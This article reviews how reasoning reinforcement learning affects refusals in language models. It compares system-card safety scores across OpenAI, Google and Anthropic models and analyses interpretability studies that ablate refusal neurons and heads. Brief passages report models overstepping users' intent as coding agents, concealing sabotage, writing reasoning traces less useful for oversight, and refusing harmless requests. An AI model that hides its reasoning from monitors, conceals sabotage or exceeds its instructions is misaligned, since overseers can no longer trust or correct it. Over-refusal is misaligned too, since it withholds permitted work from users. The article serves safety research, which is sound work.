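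OpenAI also uses Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations modelled on real use. On these, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3. The only statistically significant declines that OpenAI describes were in the fast model, on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI found that o4-mini did about as badly on the hate speech, and its researchers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. The fast model improved on requests for illicit advice, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion training. Comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 can't show what happens when a chat model first goes through reasoning RL, because o3 was already a reasoning model.

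OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking with rewards that reasoning RL normally lacks, giving it tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting this. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about them, o3 answered deceptively 87 per cent of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9 per cent. The training resembles the experiment by Shi and colleagues, who restored "I don't know" answers by rewarding them on unanswerable problems. If a habit of answering weakens refusals, rewards like these could counteract that effect, and comparing finished models would not show either effect separately.

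OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows the clearest decline from one OpenAI reasoning model to the next. In tests on hard conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell from 81.5 per cent for gpt-5-thinking to 74.7 per cent for gpt-5.1-thinking on harassment, from 88.3 to 83.9 per cent on hate, and from 95.3 to 90.1 per cent on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI calls the declines in harassment, hate and sexual content light and says it is working on them, but gives no cause. The mental health score rose from 46.6 to 68.4 per cent, and resistance to jailbreaks barely changed, from 97.4 to 96.7 per cent.

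The results for gpt-5.1-thinking on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, depended on the kind of test. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard conversations (78.5 against 81.2 per cent) but better in early measurements on live traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists scores whose largest falls from GPT-5.4 Thinking were on extremism, from 100 to 92.5 per cent, and hate, from 94.3 to 86.8 per cent. OpenAI found that the fall on hate came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, so the apparent loss was a grading error. For extremism, it offers only the general remark that most of the declines are not statistically significant. Harassment improved from 79.0 to 82.2 per cent.

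Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the GPT-5.5 system card, reports a slight decline in resistance to jailbreaks and a fall from 99.8 to 96.3 per cent on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6, when used as a coding agent, went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 had. Commentators may count both weaker resistance to prompt injection and overstepping a user's instructions as declines in safety, but they are different from refusing fewer harmful requests.

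OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's September 2026 flagship, performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every safety evaluation. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so the gain doesn't come from refusing everything. Resistance to indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. But Astra's reasoning traces have become less useful for oversight, because they contain less incriminating information and the model has more control over what it writes in them. A developer that judged safety partly from traces could therefore see an improvement that isn't real.

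### Google's Flash models

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best-known case of a disclosed decline in safety. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares it with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model without thinking, on automated tests of Google's content policies. The violation rate rose by 8.7 percentage points for text prompts and 12.9 points for prompts with images. Google publishes only these differences, not the starting rates, so readers can't tell how large the relative increase was.

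Google gives two explanations. It trained the Gemini 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely, and they are more willing to answer prompts that earlier models may have refused wrongly. Its staff also read the flagged replies and found that most were false alarms or not egregious, mainly sexual or hateful content that users had explicitly requested for creative work such as historical fiction. Separate tests by staff outside the development team found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

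The card also reports results for two versions of 2.5 Flash. The text violation rate was 4.1 points above that of 2.0 Flash in the April preview and 8.7 points above it in the June general release. Both versions are thinking models, so more than half of the final increase came after Google had added thinking. Between the two versions, the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 78.0 to 72.0 per cent, while scores for coding, science questions and instruction following rose, so the increase in violations did not simply track mathematical ability. The increase fits Google's explanation that the model had learned to do what it is asked, but Latif and colleagues found that a base model gave far fewer unsafe answers after training on instruction following.

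Users can switch off thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google could have run the safety tests in both modes, but the model card gives only one figure for each test.

Later Flash models improved on their predecessors in safety tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a 3.1-point drop in text violations, and Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* reports a further 3.9-point drop. Added together, the three changes would leave Gemini 3.5 Flash with text violations 1.7 points above 2.0 Flash, but the sum is unreliable because Google revises its tests between cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports a further improvement over 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports that the smaller model's safety improved while its unjustified refusals rose slightly. If the models received increasing amounts of reinforcement learning over this period, it did not produce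 a steady loss of safety.

### Anthropic's two modes

Anthropic publishes safety scores for the same weights with and without extended thinking, its name for a long reasoning trace before the answer. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless reply to 98.45 per cent of harmful requests in standard mode and 99.06 per cent with extended thinking. The margins of error are 0.46 and 0.36 points, so the gain is barely larger than chance could produce. Mao and colleagues found that turning thinking on made harmful answers more common in Qwen3, but they used jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic used single requests in English.

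Thinking also seems to have made Claude Opus 4.5 more cautious with harmless requests. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the model's card, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1, and refused more of them with extended thinking than without. It gave harmless replies to 99.78 per cent of harmful requests. These results and Opus 4.1's suggest that thinking makes the Claude models slightly more careful, but they don't show whether the training that taught the models to think also changed the standard mode.

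Anthropic's system cards report at least one decline in harmlessness. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall harmless rate of 97.84 per cent, 1.4 points below that of Opus 4.6. The share of harmful replies nearly tripled, from about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. Anthropic had changed the test by adding a category for illegal drugs, separating suicide and self-harm from eating disorders, and merging two categories on child abuse. Unless it retested Opus 4.6 on the new version, part of the decline could come from the new questions.

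Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations and had high harmless rates on single requests. However, its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, such as advice on making a dangerous activity safer. The harmless rate did not capture this change, which was in the quality of answers rather than how often the model refused. In the earlier system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reported some increases in misbehaviour. That model was more capable of concealing sabotage and too ready to act on its own when using a computer, though its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was similar to its predecessor's.

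The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Any difference between the two in tests of the full product would come from the safeguards.

### The comparisons side by side

The scores in this table come from different tests, so a number in one row should not be compared with a number in another.

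| Model | Compared with | What fell or rose | Developer's explanation or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | V3, its sibling | Unsafe replies up from 17.6% to 25.2%; under jailbreaks, 85.9% against 36.4% | Reasoning models depend more on external filters |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Jailbreak resistance up slightly, to at least 99.5% | On par |
| gpt-5-main (fast model) | GPT-4o | Worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, better on illicit advice | Sexual content of low severity; gains due to safe-completions |
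| gpt-5.1-thinking | gpt-5-thinking | Acceptable replies on harassment down from 81.5% to 74.7%; mental health up from 46.6% to 68.4% | "Light regressions", no cause given |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Hate down from 94.3% to 86.8%; extremism down from 100% to 92.5% | Hate score due to permitted translation requests; most other falls not significant |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Level or better on all safety evaluations | New robustness training |
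| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no thinking | Text violations up 8.7 points; image prompts up 12.9 | Closer instruction following; mostly false alarms or not egregious |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text violations down 3.1 points | Better on safety and tone, with few unjustified refusals |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | Same weights, thinking off | Harmless replies up from 98.45% to 99.06% | Margins of about 0.4 points |
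| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Harmless replies down 1.4 points, to 97.84% | Test categories changed |

### Why a card rarely isolates reasoning RL

Developers change many things at once when they release a new model. OpenAI introduced safe-completions across the GPT-5 family at the same time as it replaced o3. For Astra, it changed the mixture of pretraining data, the grading during reinforcement learning and the training against jailbreaks. Any of these changes could raise or lower refusals, so a flat score could mean that reasoning RL caused no safety loss, or that it caused a large one that new safety training offset before release.

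Ordinary updates can change safety scores more than a new generation of reasoning model does. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, made between August and October 2025 after work with more than 170 mental health experts. The model's score for acceptable replies in hard mental health conversations rose from 25.1 to 94.4 per cent, and its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 68.3 to 85.0 per cent.

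An update aimed at style can also lower safety-related scores. In October 2026 OpenAI made the free version of ChatGPT briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), its score on OpenAI's mental health benchmark fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97, and its scores for health advice fell too. These benchmarks measure good advice as well as the avoidance of harm.

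The tests also change over time. OpenAI published scores for gpt-5.1-thinking on its hard conversations in November 2025 and again in April 2026. The model's score for non-violent illicit requests rose from 86.0 to 99.0 per cent, while its score for violence fell from 93.0 to 80.0 per cent. Both changes are larger than any decline that OpenAI reported between gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5.1-thinking. The model may have been updated, since OpenAI uses the latest versions of older models as baselines, but 13-point changes in opposite directions suggest that the questions or the grader changed too. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from different cards generally should not be compared. A trend built from several cards probably reflects changes in the tests as much as changes in the models.

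The way developers choose hard prompts also biases results in favour of newer models. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Suppose that two equally safe models each give a harmful answer to 10 requests in 1,000, but not to the same ones. On a test made from the older model's 10 failures, the older model would score 0 per cent and the newer one 100 per cent. The newer model would still score 100 per cent if it failed on 30 other requests, which would make it three times worse overall. The effect is milder in real test sets, which draw on several models, but it still favours the newer model. OpenAI acknowledges this bias for one of Astra's jailbreak tests. It had designed the attacks to defeat earlier models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse. A decline on such a test, like the one in gpt-5.1-thinking, is therefore more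 convincing than a flat result or a modest improvement.

Failure rates on hard prompts are also a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 broke its policy in 17.8 per cent of the difficult harassment conversations, but estimated the rate at 0.056 per cent of turns in traffic like that of real users, about 300 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* gives an equivalent estimate of 0.047 per cent for the earlier model. The two estimates come from different samples of traffic, so the higher figure for GPT-5.5 does not establish that it breaks the policy more often.

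When a model scores close to 100 per cent on a test of plain requests, as Opus 4.5 did with 99.78 per cent, the result is a poor guide to how it handles disguised requests.

The earlier model used for comparison in a system card is seldom the one the new model was trained from. For example, o3 is the product predecessor of gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI does not say that it trained one from the other. DeepSeek is unusual in naming a common base for both of its models. Developers also do not disclose in the cards whether the reasoning model and its baseline had the same refusal training before reasoning RL began.

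### Disclosures that would isolate it

The most useful disclosure would be safety scores for the same model just before and just after its reasoning RL stage, measured with the usual controls and no external filter. The developer could keep the weights private but would need to say whether the stage included safety prompts or preference rewards, since those could hide a loss of safety.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate versions of R1 and the finished model on 21 measures of ability, but it reports safety results only for the finished model. The first two intermediate versions, Dev1 and Dev2, come from before and after R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verified answers, the required format and consistent language. Testing both on the 1,120 safety questions would have nearly isolated the effect of reasoning RL.

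The final round would be an even better test. Before it, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included some of V3's conversational data, so Dev3, the version that entered the round, may have started with more refusal behavior that RL could erode. Comparing safety scores for Dev3, the model at step 1,300 (just before the safety and helpfulness rewards began), and the finished R1 would separate any loss during reasoning RL from any repair by the safety reward.

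DeepSeek's other scores suggest that the preference rewards did more to change R1's behaviour in conversation. In the first round, its win rate rose from 50.1 to 55.8 per cent on AlpacaEval but fell from 77.0 to 73.2 on ArenaHard, a similar test. In the final round, it rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, while the AIME score barely moved. Refusals may have followed the same pattern, but DeepSeek published no results that test this.

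The Allen Institute for AI comes closest to full disclosure, with refusal scores for Olmo 3 before, during and after reinforcement learning, although its rewards also covered conversation and instruction following. No developer of the most capable models seems to publish refusal scores from before and after a reasoning RL stage, though they probably have comparable results. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Publishing refusal scores from those reviews, along with what each training stage rewarded, would let outsiders see whether reasoning RL weakened refusals and whether later safety training restored them.

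## Why refusal fails inside reasoning-trained models

Tests of finished models show how often a model refuses, but not what changed inside it when refusals became rarer. Four studies have looked for the cause in models' internal states, and all four find that a model can register a request as harmful and still answer it. They disagree about where refusal fails, and none of them involved training a model with reasoning RL.

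### Refusal as a direction

Some behaviours correspond to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that represent the text at each layer (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B). Yong and Bach's compliance direction is one example. Pushing the activations along such a direction makes the behaviour more likely, and pushing them the opposite way makes it less likely.

The same method of comparing average activations can find a direction for refusal itself. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, took 520 harmful prompts and paired each with a standard refusal and with the opening of a compliant answer. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text. The safety direction at a layer is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

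$$\hat S=\frac{\bar h_{refuse}-\bar h_{comply}}{\|\bar h_{refuse}-\bar h_{comply}\|}$$

The displacement caused by later training is the part of the change in activations that lies along this direction:

$$d=(h_{after}-h_{before})\cdot\hat S$$

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (5, 3) for refusals and (2, 3) for compliance. The difference is (3, 0), so the safety direction is (1, 0). If training moves the activations for a harmful prompt from (4, 2) to (2.5, 6), the displacement along this direction is −1.5, a shift towards compliance. The larger change in the second number doesn't affect the displacement, because refusals and compliant answers have the same average there.

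The meaning of the direction depends on the texts used to find it. Zhu and colleagues adapted a 2024 method by Arditi and colleagues, who compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. A direction found that way may reflect whether the model recognises harm. Comparing two replies to the same harmful prompt comes closer to isolating the choice between refusing and complying, but if every comparison uses the same refusal, the direction may partly reflect its wording.

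A direction in a model's activations can predict refusals without causing them. To test for causation, researchers have to change the activations or switch off the parts of the model that produce them, then check whether the replies change.

### Neurons shared by mathematics and refusal

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward layers. They fine-tuned eight open models, with about 1 to 50 billion weights, on solutions to mathematics problems. The training was supervised, and most of the solutions were short, unlike the long traces of a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 judged the models' replies to harmful requests.

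On average, the rate of harmful replies rose by about 1 percentage point after training on simple arithmetic and about 5 points after training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The increase varied widely between models. After GSM8K training, it was 14.2 points for Mixtral-8x7B and 0.3 points for a small OLMo model. In a control experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the same problems but trained the models only to copy out part of the text. The rate barely changed (−0.05 points), so exposure to mathematical text was not enough to weaken refusals.

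They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite long solutions in two versions, one that used lazy reasoning habits, such as seeking easy confirmation of a first guess, and one that avoided them. The lazy version raised the rate of harmful replies in all eight models, by about 15 points on average, while the careful version lowered it in five of the eight. Mixtral's rate rose by 29 points even with the careful version, so lazy reasoning can't be the whole cause.

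To find the neurons that matter for refusal, Yan and colleagues reworded harmful requests so that the models reliably refused them, and looked for the neurons whose activity increased most relative to the original wording. They then set those neurons to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Change in harmful replies (points) | Change in mathematics accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to refusal | +13.3 | −18.2 |
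| Same number, chosen at random | −2.2 | −7.3 |

Yan and colleagues take the loss of mathematics accuracy as evidence that the two abilities share neurons. But their method selects neurons with large activations, and switching off very active neurons may damage almost any ability. A better control would switch off equally active neurons that have no link to refusal, and also test an unrelated skill such as translation.

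They then looked for a measure that tracks the loss of refusals during training. Their score combines the fall in activations on harmful requests, *a*, with the rise in activations on mathematics, *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). It is high only when both changes are large. For example, values of 1 and 9 give 1.8, although their ordinary average is 5. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful replies. The average correlation over four models was 0.65, compared with 0.23 for KL divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be the best predictor of the loss of general skills.

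The rise in mathematics activations alone averaged 0.54, so adding the safety half improved the prediction only a little. Checkpoints from one run also tend to change steadily in many ways at once, so unrelated quantities can correlate strongly across eight of them.

Yan and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-4B has an empty space where its trace would be, and certain heads, mostly in the lower layers, attend strongly to that space when the model is about to refuse. Removing them lowered the model's internal refusal signal more than removing random heads did. With thinking on, one of these heads instead attended to the label that introduces the model's turn. This suggests that part of the model's refusal behaviour depends on having no trace, but the published removal results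 show a change only in the internal signal, not in the replies.

### A refusal signal that drops just before the answer

A reasoning model may carry a strong refusal signal through its trace, then lose it in the last few tokens. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, call this drop the refusal cliff. They list ten released models and class five as trained with verifiable rewards, including QwQ and Qwen3-Thinking, and five as distilled. Three of the distilled models are students of R1, and two are from the RealSafe-R1 series. They did not test the models' parents, so the study can't show what reasoning training changed.

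The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at one token and outputs a probability of refusal. They trained it on the final token before the answer, using refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. It classified more than 95 per cent of new examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the reasoning trace. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed at a level similar to that of well-aligned models, and fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close the trace. Qwen3-Thinking and a Phi model showed little or no such drop.

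The probe's training data pairs every refusal with a harmful request and every ordinary answer with a harmless one, so the probe may partly measure whether the request is harmful. If so, the high score during thinking would show only that the model recognises harm, not that it intends to refuse. Yin and colleagues also trained the probe at one position and used it at hundreds of others, where its scores are less certain.

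In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora found that a probe on the first thinking token predicts whether open models from the GPT-OSS, Phi, OLMo and Qwen families will refuse. This is hard to reconcile with a late switch from refusal to compliance. Yong and Bach also found that s1.1-7B had a higher compliance score than its parent before it began to reason. These results could be consistent with the cliff if the outcome is largely settled at the start but takes effect in the closing tokens. The cliff would then mark the point where the probe used to measure it begins to reflect that outcome.

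The best evidence that the closing tokens matter is an intervention by Yin and colleagues. They passed each attention head's output at the cliff through the probe separately and found a small number of heads, spread over the deeper layers, that pushed the score towards compliance. When they switched off the 3 per cent of heads that did this most, the ASR fell below 10 per cent. They acknowledge that removing heads can harm other abilities, and that removing many can make the model's output collapse. They report no test of harmless requests with the heads removed, so the model may have begun to refuse those too.

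They used the cliff to choose data for repairing the model. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they computed how far the refusal score fell from its plateau to the end of the trace, then fine-tuned the model on the 700 examples with the largest falls, 1.7 per cent of the set. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. MMLU-Pro is a hard general-knowledge test.

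| Repair data | Examples | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Whole set | About 40,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.9% |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,566 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 43.7% |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 44.7% |

The 700 examples removed most of the harmful answers and reduced knowledge less than the full set did, but they left six times as many successful jailbreaks on WildJailbreak as the full set. The comparison also didn't include 700 randomly chosen examples. Yong and Bach needed only 50 ordinary safety examples to prevent most of the loss in s1.1-7B, so a small random sample might do as well, and the benefit could come mostly from the number of examples rather than the cliff.

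### A penalty on movement along the safety direction

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-weight instruct versions of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 reasoning traces distilled from another model. This was reasoning SFT with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The share of harmful answers on the 300 HEx-PHI prompts rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent in the smaller model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent in the larger. Reasoning scores hardly moved, so the models lost refusals without becoming much better at mathematics. The same recipe did not weaken refusals in other models:

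| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Reasoning traces | 10.0% | 20.3% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning traces | 13.3% | 25.3% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run 1 | Reasoning traces | 7.0% | 6.3% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, run 2 | Reasoning traces | 7.0% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
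| Gemma 3 4B | Reasoning traces | 12.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | Reasoning traces | 34.0% | 30.7% | 26.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MetaMathQA, short solutions | 10.0% | 12.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |

Only two of the seven runs show a clear safety loss. How often the models wrote reasoning traces may help explain why. The 14-billion-weight model started a trace in only one of its 300 replies to harmful prompts, while the 3- and 7-billion-weight models did so in 46 and 60 per cent of theirs. In those two models, about 40 per cent of the replies with a trace were harmful, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of those without one. The prompts in the two groups may differ, however, because the model determines when it writes a trace. Gemma and Ministral are harder to interpret because their training settings differed and they got worse at mathematics.

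Zhu and colleagues then trained two probes on each of the affected models. The first separates harmful from harmless prompts and was about 98 per cent accurate before and after fine-tuning. The second predicts whether the model will refuse a harmful prompt, and its accuracy fell after fine-tuning to that of always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it.

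The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-weight model refused about 91 per cent of the prompts, so always guessing "refuse" would be right equally often. The first layer where the probe beat that baseline did so by less than one percentage point. The harm probe's task was also easy, because the harmless prompts were everyday instructions rather than harmless requests that look dangerous.

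They also looked for a conflict between reasoning and safety by computing a reasoning direction from correct and incorrect solutions. It pointed slightly away from the safety direction through the middle and later layers. The cosine between the two, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.13 in the layers they focused on. However, the correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own, so the reasoning direction may partly reflect the difference between human and model writing.

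For the repair, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M} d_l^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the reasoning traces, *M* is a set of layers and *d_l* is the displacement at layer *l*. During training, each reasoning example also passes through a copy of the original model, and the penalty applies only to movement away from that copy along the safety direction. The loss uses no safety examples, although the safety direction comes from harmful prompts.

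Zhu and colleagues chose the layers by comparing how much fine-tuning had changed the activations for harmful and for harmless prompts. In the 7-billion-weight model, penalising layers 15 to 19 reduced the rate of harmful answers to 11.3 per cent, slightly below the original 13.3. In the 3-billion-weight model, penalising layers 20 to 26 achieved little, leaving the rate at 18.7 per cent, because displacement remained in later layers that the penalty didn't cover. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the rate down to 10.0 per cent. In the larger model, however, adding layers 20 to 23 to the penalty raised the rate to 19.3 per cent.

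The penalty's effect carried over here from reasoning examples to harmful prompts. In the larger model, the average displacement on harmful prompts in the penalised layers was −7.08 without the penalty and +0.05 with it. The paper argues that the effect carries over because LoRA adds the same matrices whatever the input, but that doesn't follow, since the same matrices can shift the activations by very different amounts on different inputs.

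The headline rates overstate how well the repair worked. After the repair, the 3-billion-weight model wrote a trace for every harmful prompt, but 181 of its 300 replies were repetitive loops, 56 of them with some harmful content, and only 89 were ordinary refusals. A judge that reads only the final answer would tend to count a reply stuck in a loop as harmless. The 7-billion-weight model became safer mainly because it wrote traces for fewer prompts, 18 per cent instead of 60. About 40 per cent of its replies with traces were still harmful.

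Changing the strength of the penalty, *γ*, had no consistent effect on the smaller model. The share of harmful answers was 7.7 per cent with *γ* at 0.01, 18.0 per cent at 0.1 and 10.0 per cent at 0.5, the value that Zhu and colleagues chose. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of this size may reflect chance in training. Scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger.

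### The last layers after ordinary fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues studied refusals after supervised fine-tuning on everyday instructions, with no reasoning traces and no reinforcement learning. Their results are relevant because they test a rival explanation, gradient conflict, in which a few training examples push the weights directly against the safety training. If that explanation is right, removing those examples should preserve refusals.

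They ranked harmless examples by how strongly each one's update conflicted with safety, then trained on the 100 with the least conflict. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training, this produced an ASR of 54.2 per cent, against 83.0 per cent for 100 random examples. Avoiding conflict reduced the damage but left most of it. With a second ranking method and a more heavily safety-trained version, the low-conflict examples did slightly more damage than random ones, with ASRs of 70.6 and 63.4 per cent respectively.

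Guo and colleagues propose instead that safety training teaches the model to route harmful requests to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing near the output. They measured how sensitive refusals were to small weight changes at each layer. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the sensitivity for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They also converted the activations at each layer into scores for words that begin a refusal or a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

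They also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, just before it wrote its first word. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9 per cent of the safe model's preference for refusal, and copying in the opposite direction removed the safe model's refusals. They take this as proof that the last layer controls the switch, but the result is close to guaranteed because the model computes its next word almost directly from those activations. Patching earlier layers restored less, a more informative result, which suggests that the two models diverge late in the network.

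Fine-tuning with LoRA did much less harm at first than fine-tuning all the weights. After 100 examples, the standard Llama instruct model had an ASR of 2.4 per cent with LoRA and 75.4 per cent with full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA figure had risen to 44.8 per cent. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to zero after training on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

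Yong and Bach restored refusals in s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples, without lowering its MATH500 score. This counts against the strongest form of Yan and colleagues' claim, because if refusal and mathematics competed for the same neurons, restoring refusals should greatly weaken reasoning. All of these results would fit if the two abilities shared only some neurons and the model had enough spare capacity for both.

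### What must be repeated on models trained by reinforcement learning

| Study | Training behind the internal analysis | Evidence about reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | SFT on written mathematics solutions; Qwen3-4B as released | None on the effect of training |
| Yin and colleagues | Released models, some trained by RL and some distilled; repair by SFT on distilled models | Internal scores only, with no parent models |
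| Zhu and colleagues | Reasoning SFT with LoRA | None |
| Guo and colleagues | SFT on everyday instructions | None |

These explanations may not apply to reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own text and seems to disturb its existing behaviour less. Testing this requires a run in which reasoning RL weakens refusals. The 32-billion-weight instruct model that Cho and colleagues trained is a candidate, but its rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose by only 5.8 points. Most prompts would get the same verdict before and after training, leaving few that could show what changed. A longer run on harder problems, starting from a model that refuses reliably, would give more cases to analyse.

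Researchers would then need to recompute the safety direction at every checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from the original model and a one-paragraph refusal. A model that has learned to deliberate before declining may represent refusal differently, so movement along the old direction could look like a loss of refusal even when the model still refuses. The refusal probe should also be trained only on harmful prompts, some refused and some answered, so that it can't succeed just by recognising harm.

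Yin and colleagues' experiment would be more informative if it also tested the parent model. If the heads that suppress refusal already do so in the parent, reasoning training didn't create them, though it may have made them matter more. The experiment should also measure over-refusal and mathematics accuracy with the heads switched off.

Zhu and colleagues' penalty could be added to the reinforcement learning objective almost unchanged, with the displacement computed on the model's sampled answers. Its effect over thousands of steps is uncertain. In the 3-billion-weight model, the displacement persisted in layers the penalty didn't cover after only three passes through 10,000 examples, and a long run has many more updates that could change the model in ways the penalty doesn't cover.

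The public Olmo 3 checkpoints would be a useful contrast because the 32-billion-weight Think model's refusals rose during reinforcement learning. If its activations also moved away from the safety direction, that movement is not enough on its own to cause a safety loss. The measurements take little compute for small models. Zhu and colleagues' diagnostics took about two hours on a single graphics processor.

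## Adding safety prompts and safety rewards to reasoning reinforcement learning

The simplest way to protect refusals during reasoning RL is to mix some harmful requests into the training problems and reward the model for safe replies. Experiments with such rewards have made small reasoning models much safer, usually with little visible loss in mathematics. Most of these experiments repaired models that had already been through reasoning training, so they are weak evidence that mixing in harmful requests would preserve refusals during a long run on mathematics and code.

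### A batch with three kinds of prompt

The mixture needs three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward. A program checks the answers to mathematics and coding problems, as in any reasoning RL. Harmful requests earn a reward for a safe reply, and harmless requests that look harmful earn one for a helpful reply. If *λ* is the share of each kind in the training data, the quantity to maximise is

$$J=\lambda_{m}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{correct}]+\lambda_{h}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{safe}]+\lambda_{b}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{helpful}]$$

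Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used 3,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The table shows an invented batch with the same shares, four answers to each prompt, and advantages calculated with the GRPO formula.

| Prompt | What earns the reward | Rewards | Advantages |
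|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem | Correct answer | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Geometry problem | Correct answer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Coding problem | Passing the tests | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| "How do I get into my neighbour's email?" | Safe reply | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Helpful reply | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

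Training on the email request makes the one refusal in its group more likely and the three harmful answers less likely. Training on the Python question makes two refusals less likely. Both updates change the same weights, so the model can satisfy both only by distinguishing the two kinds of request. Because GRPO compares answers only within a group, the three rewards don't need a common scale.

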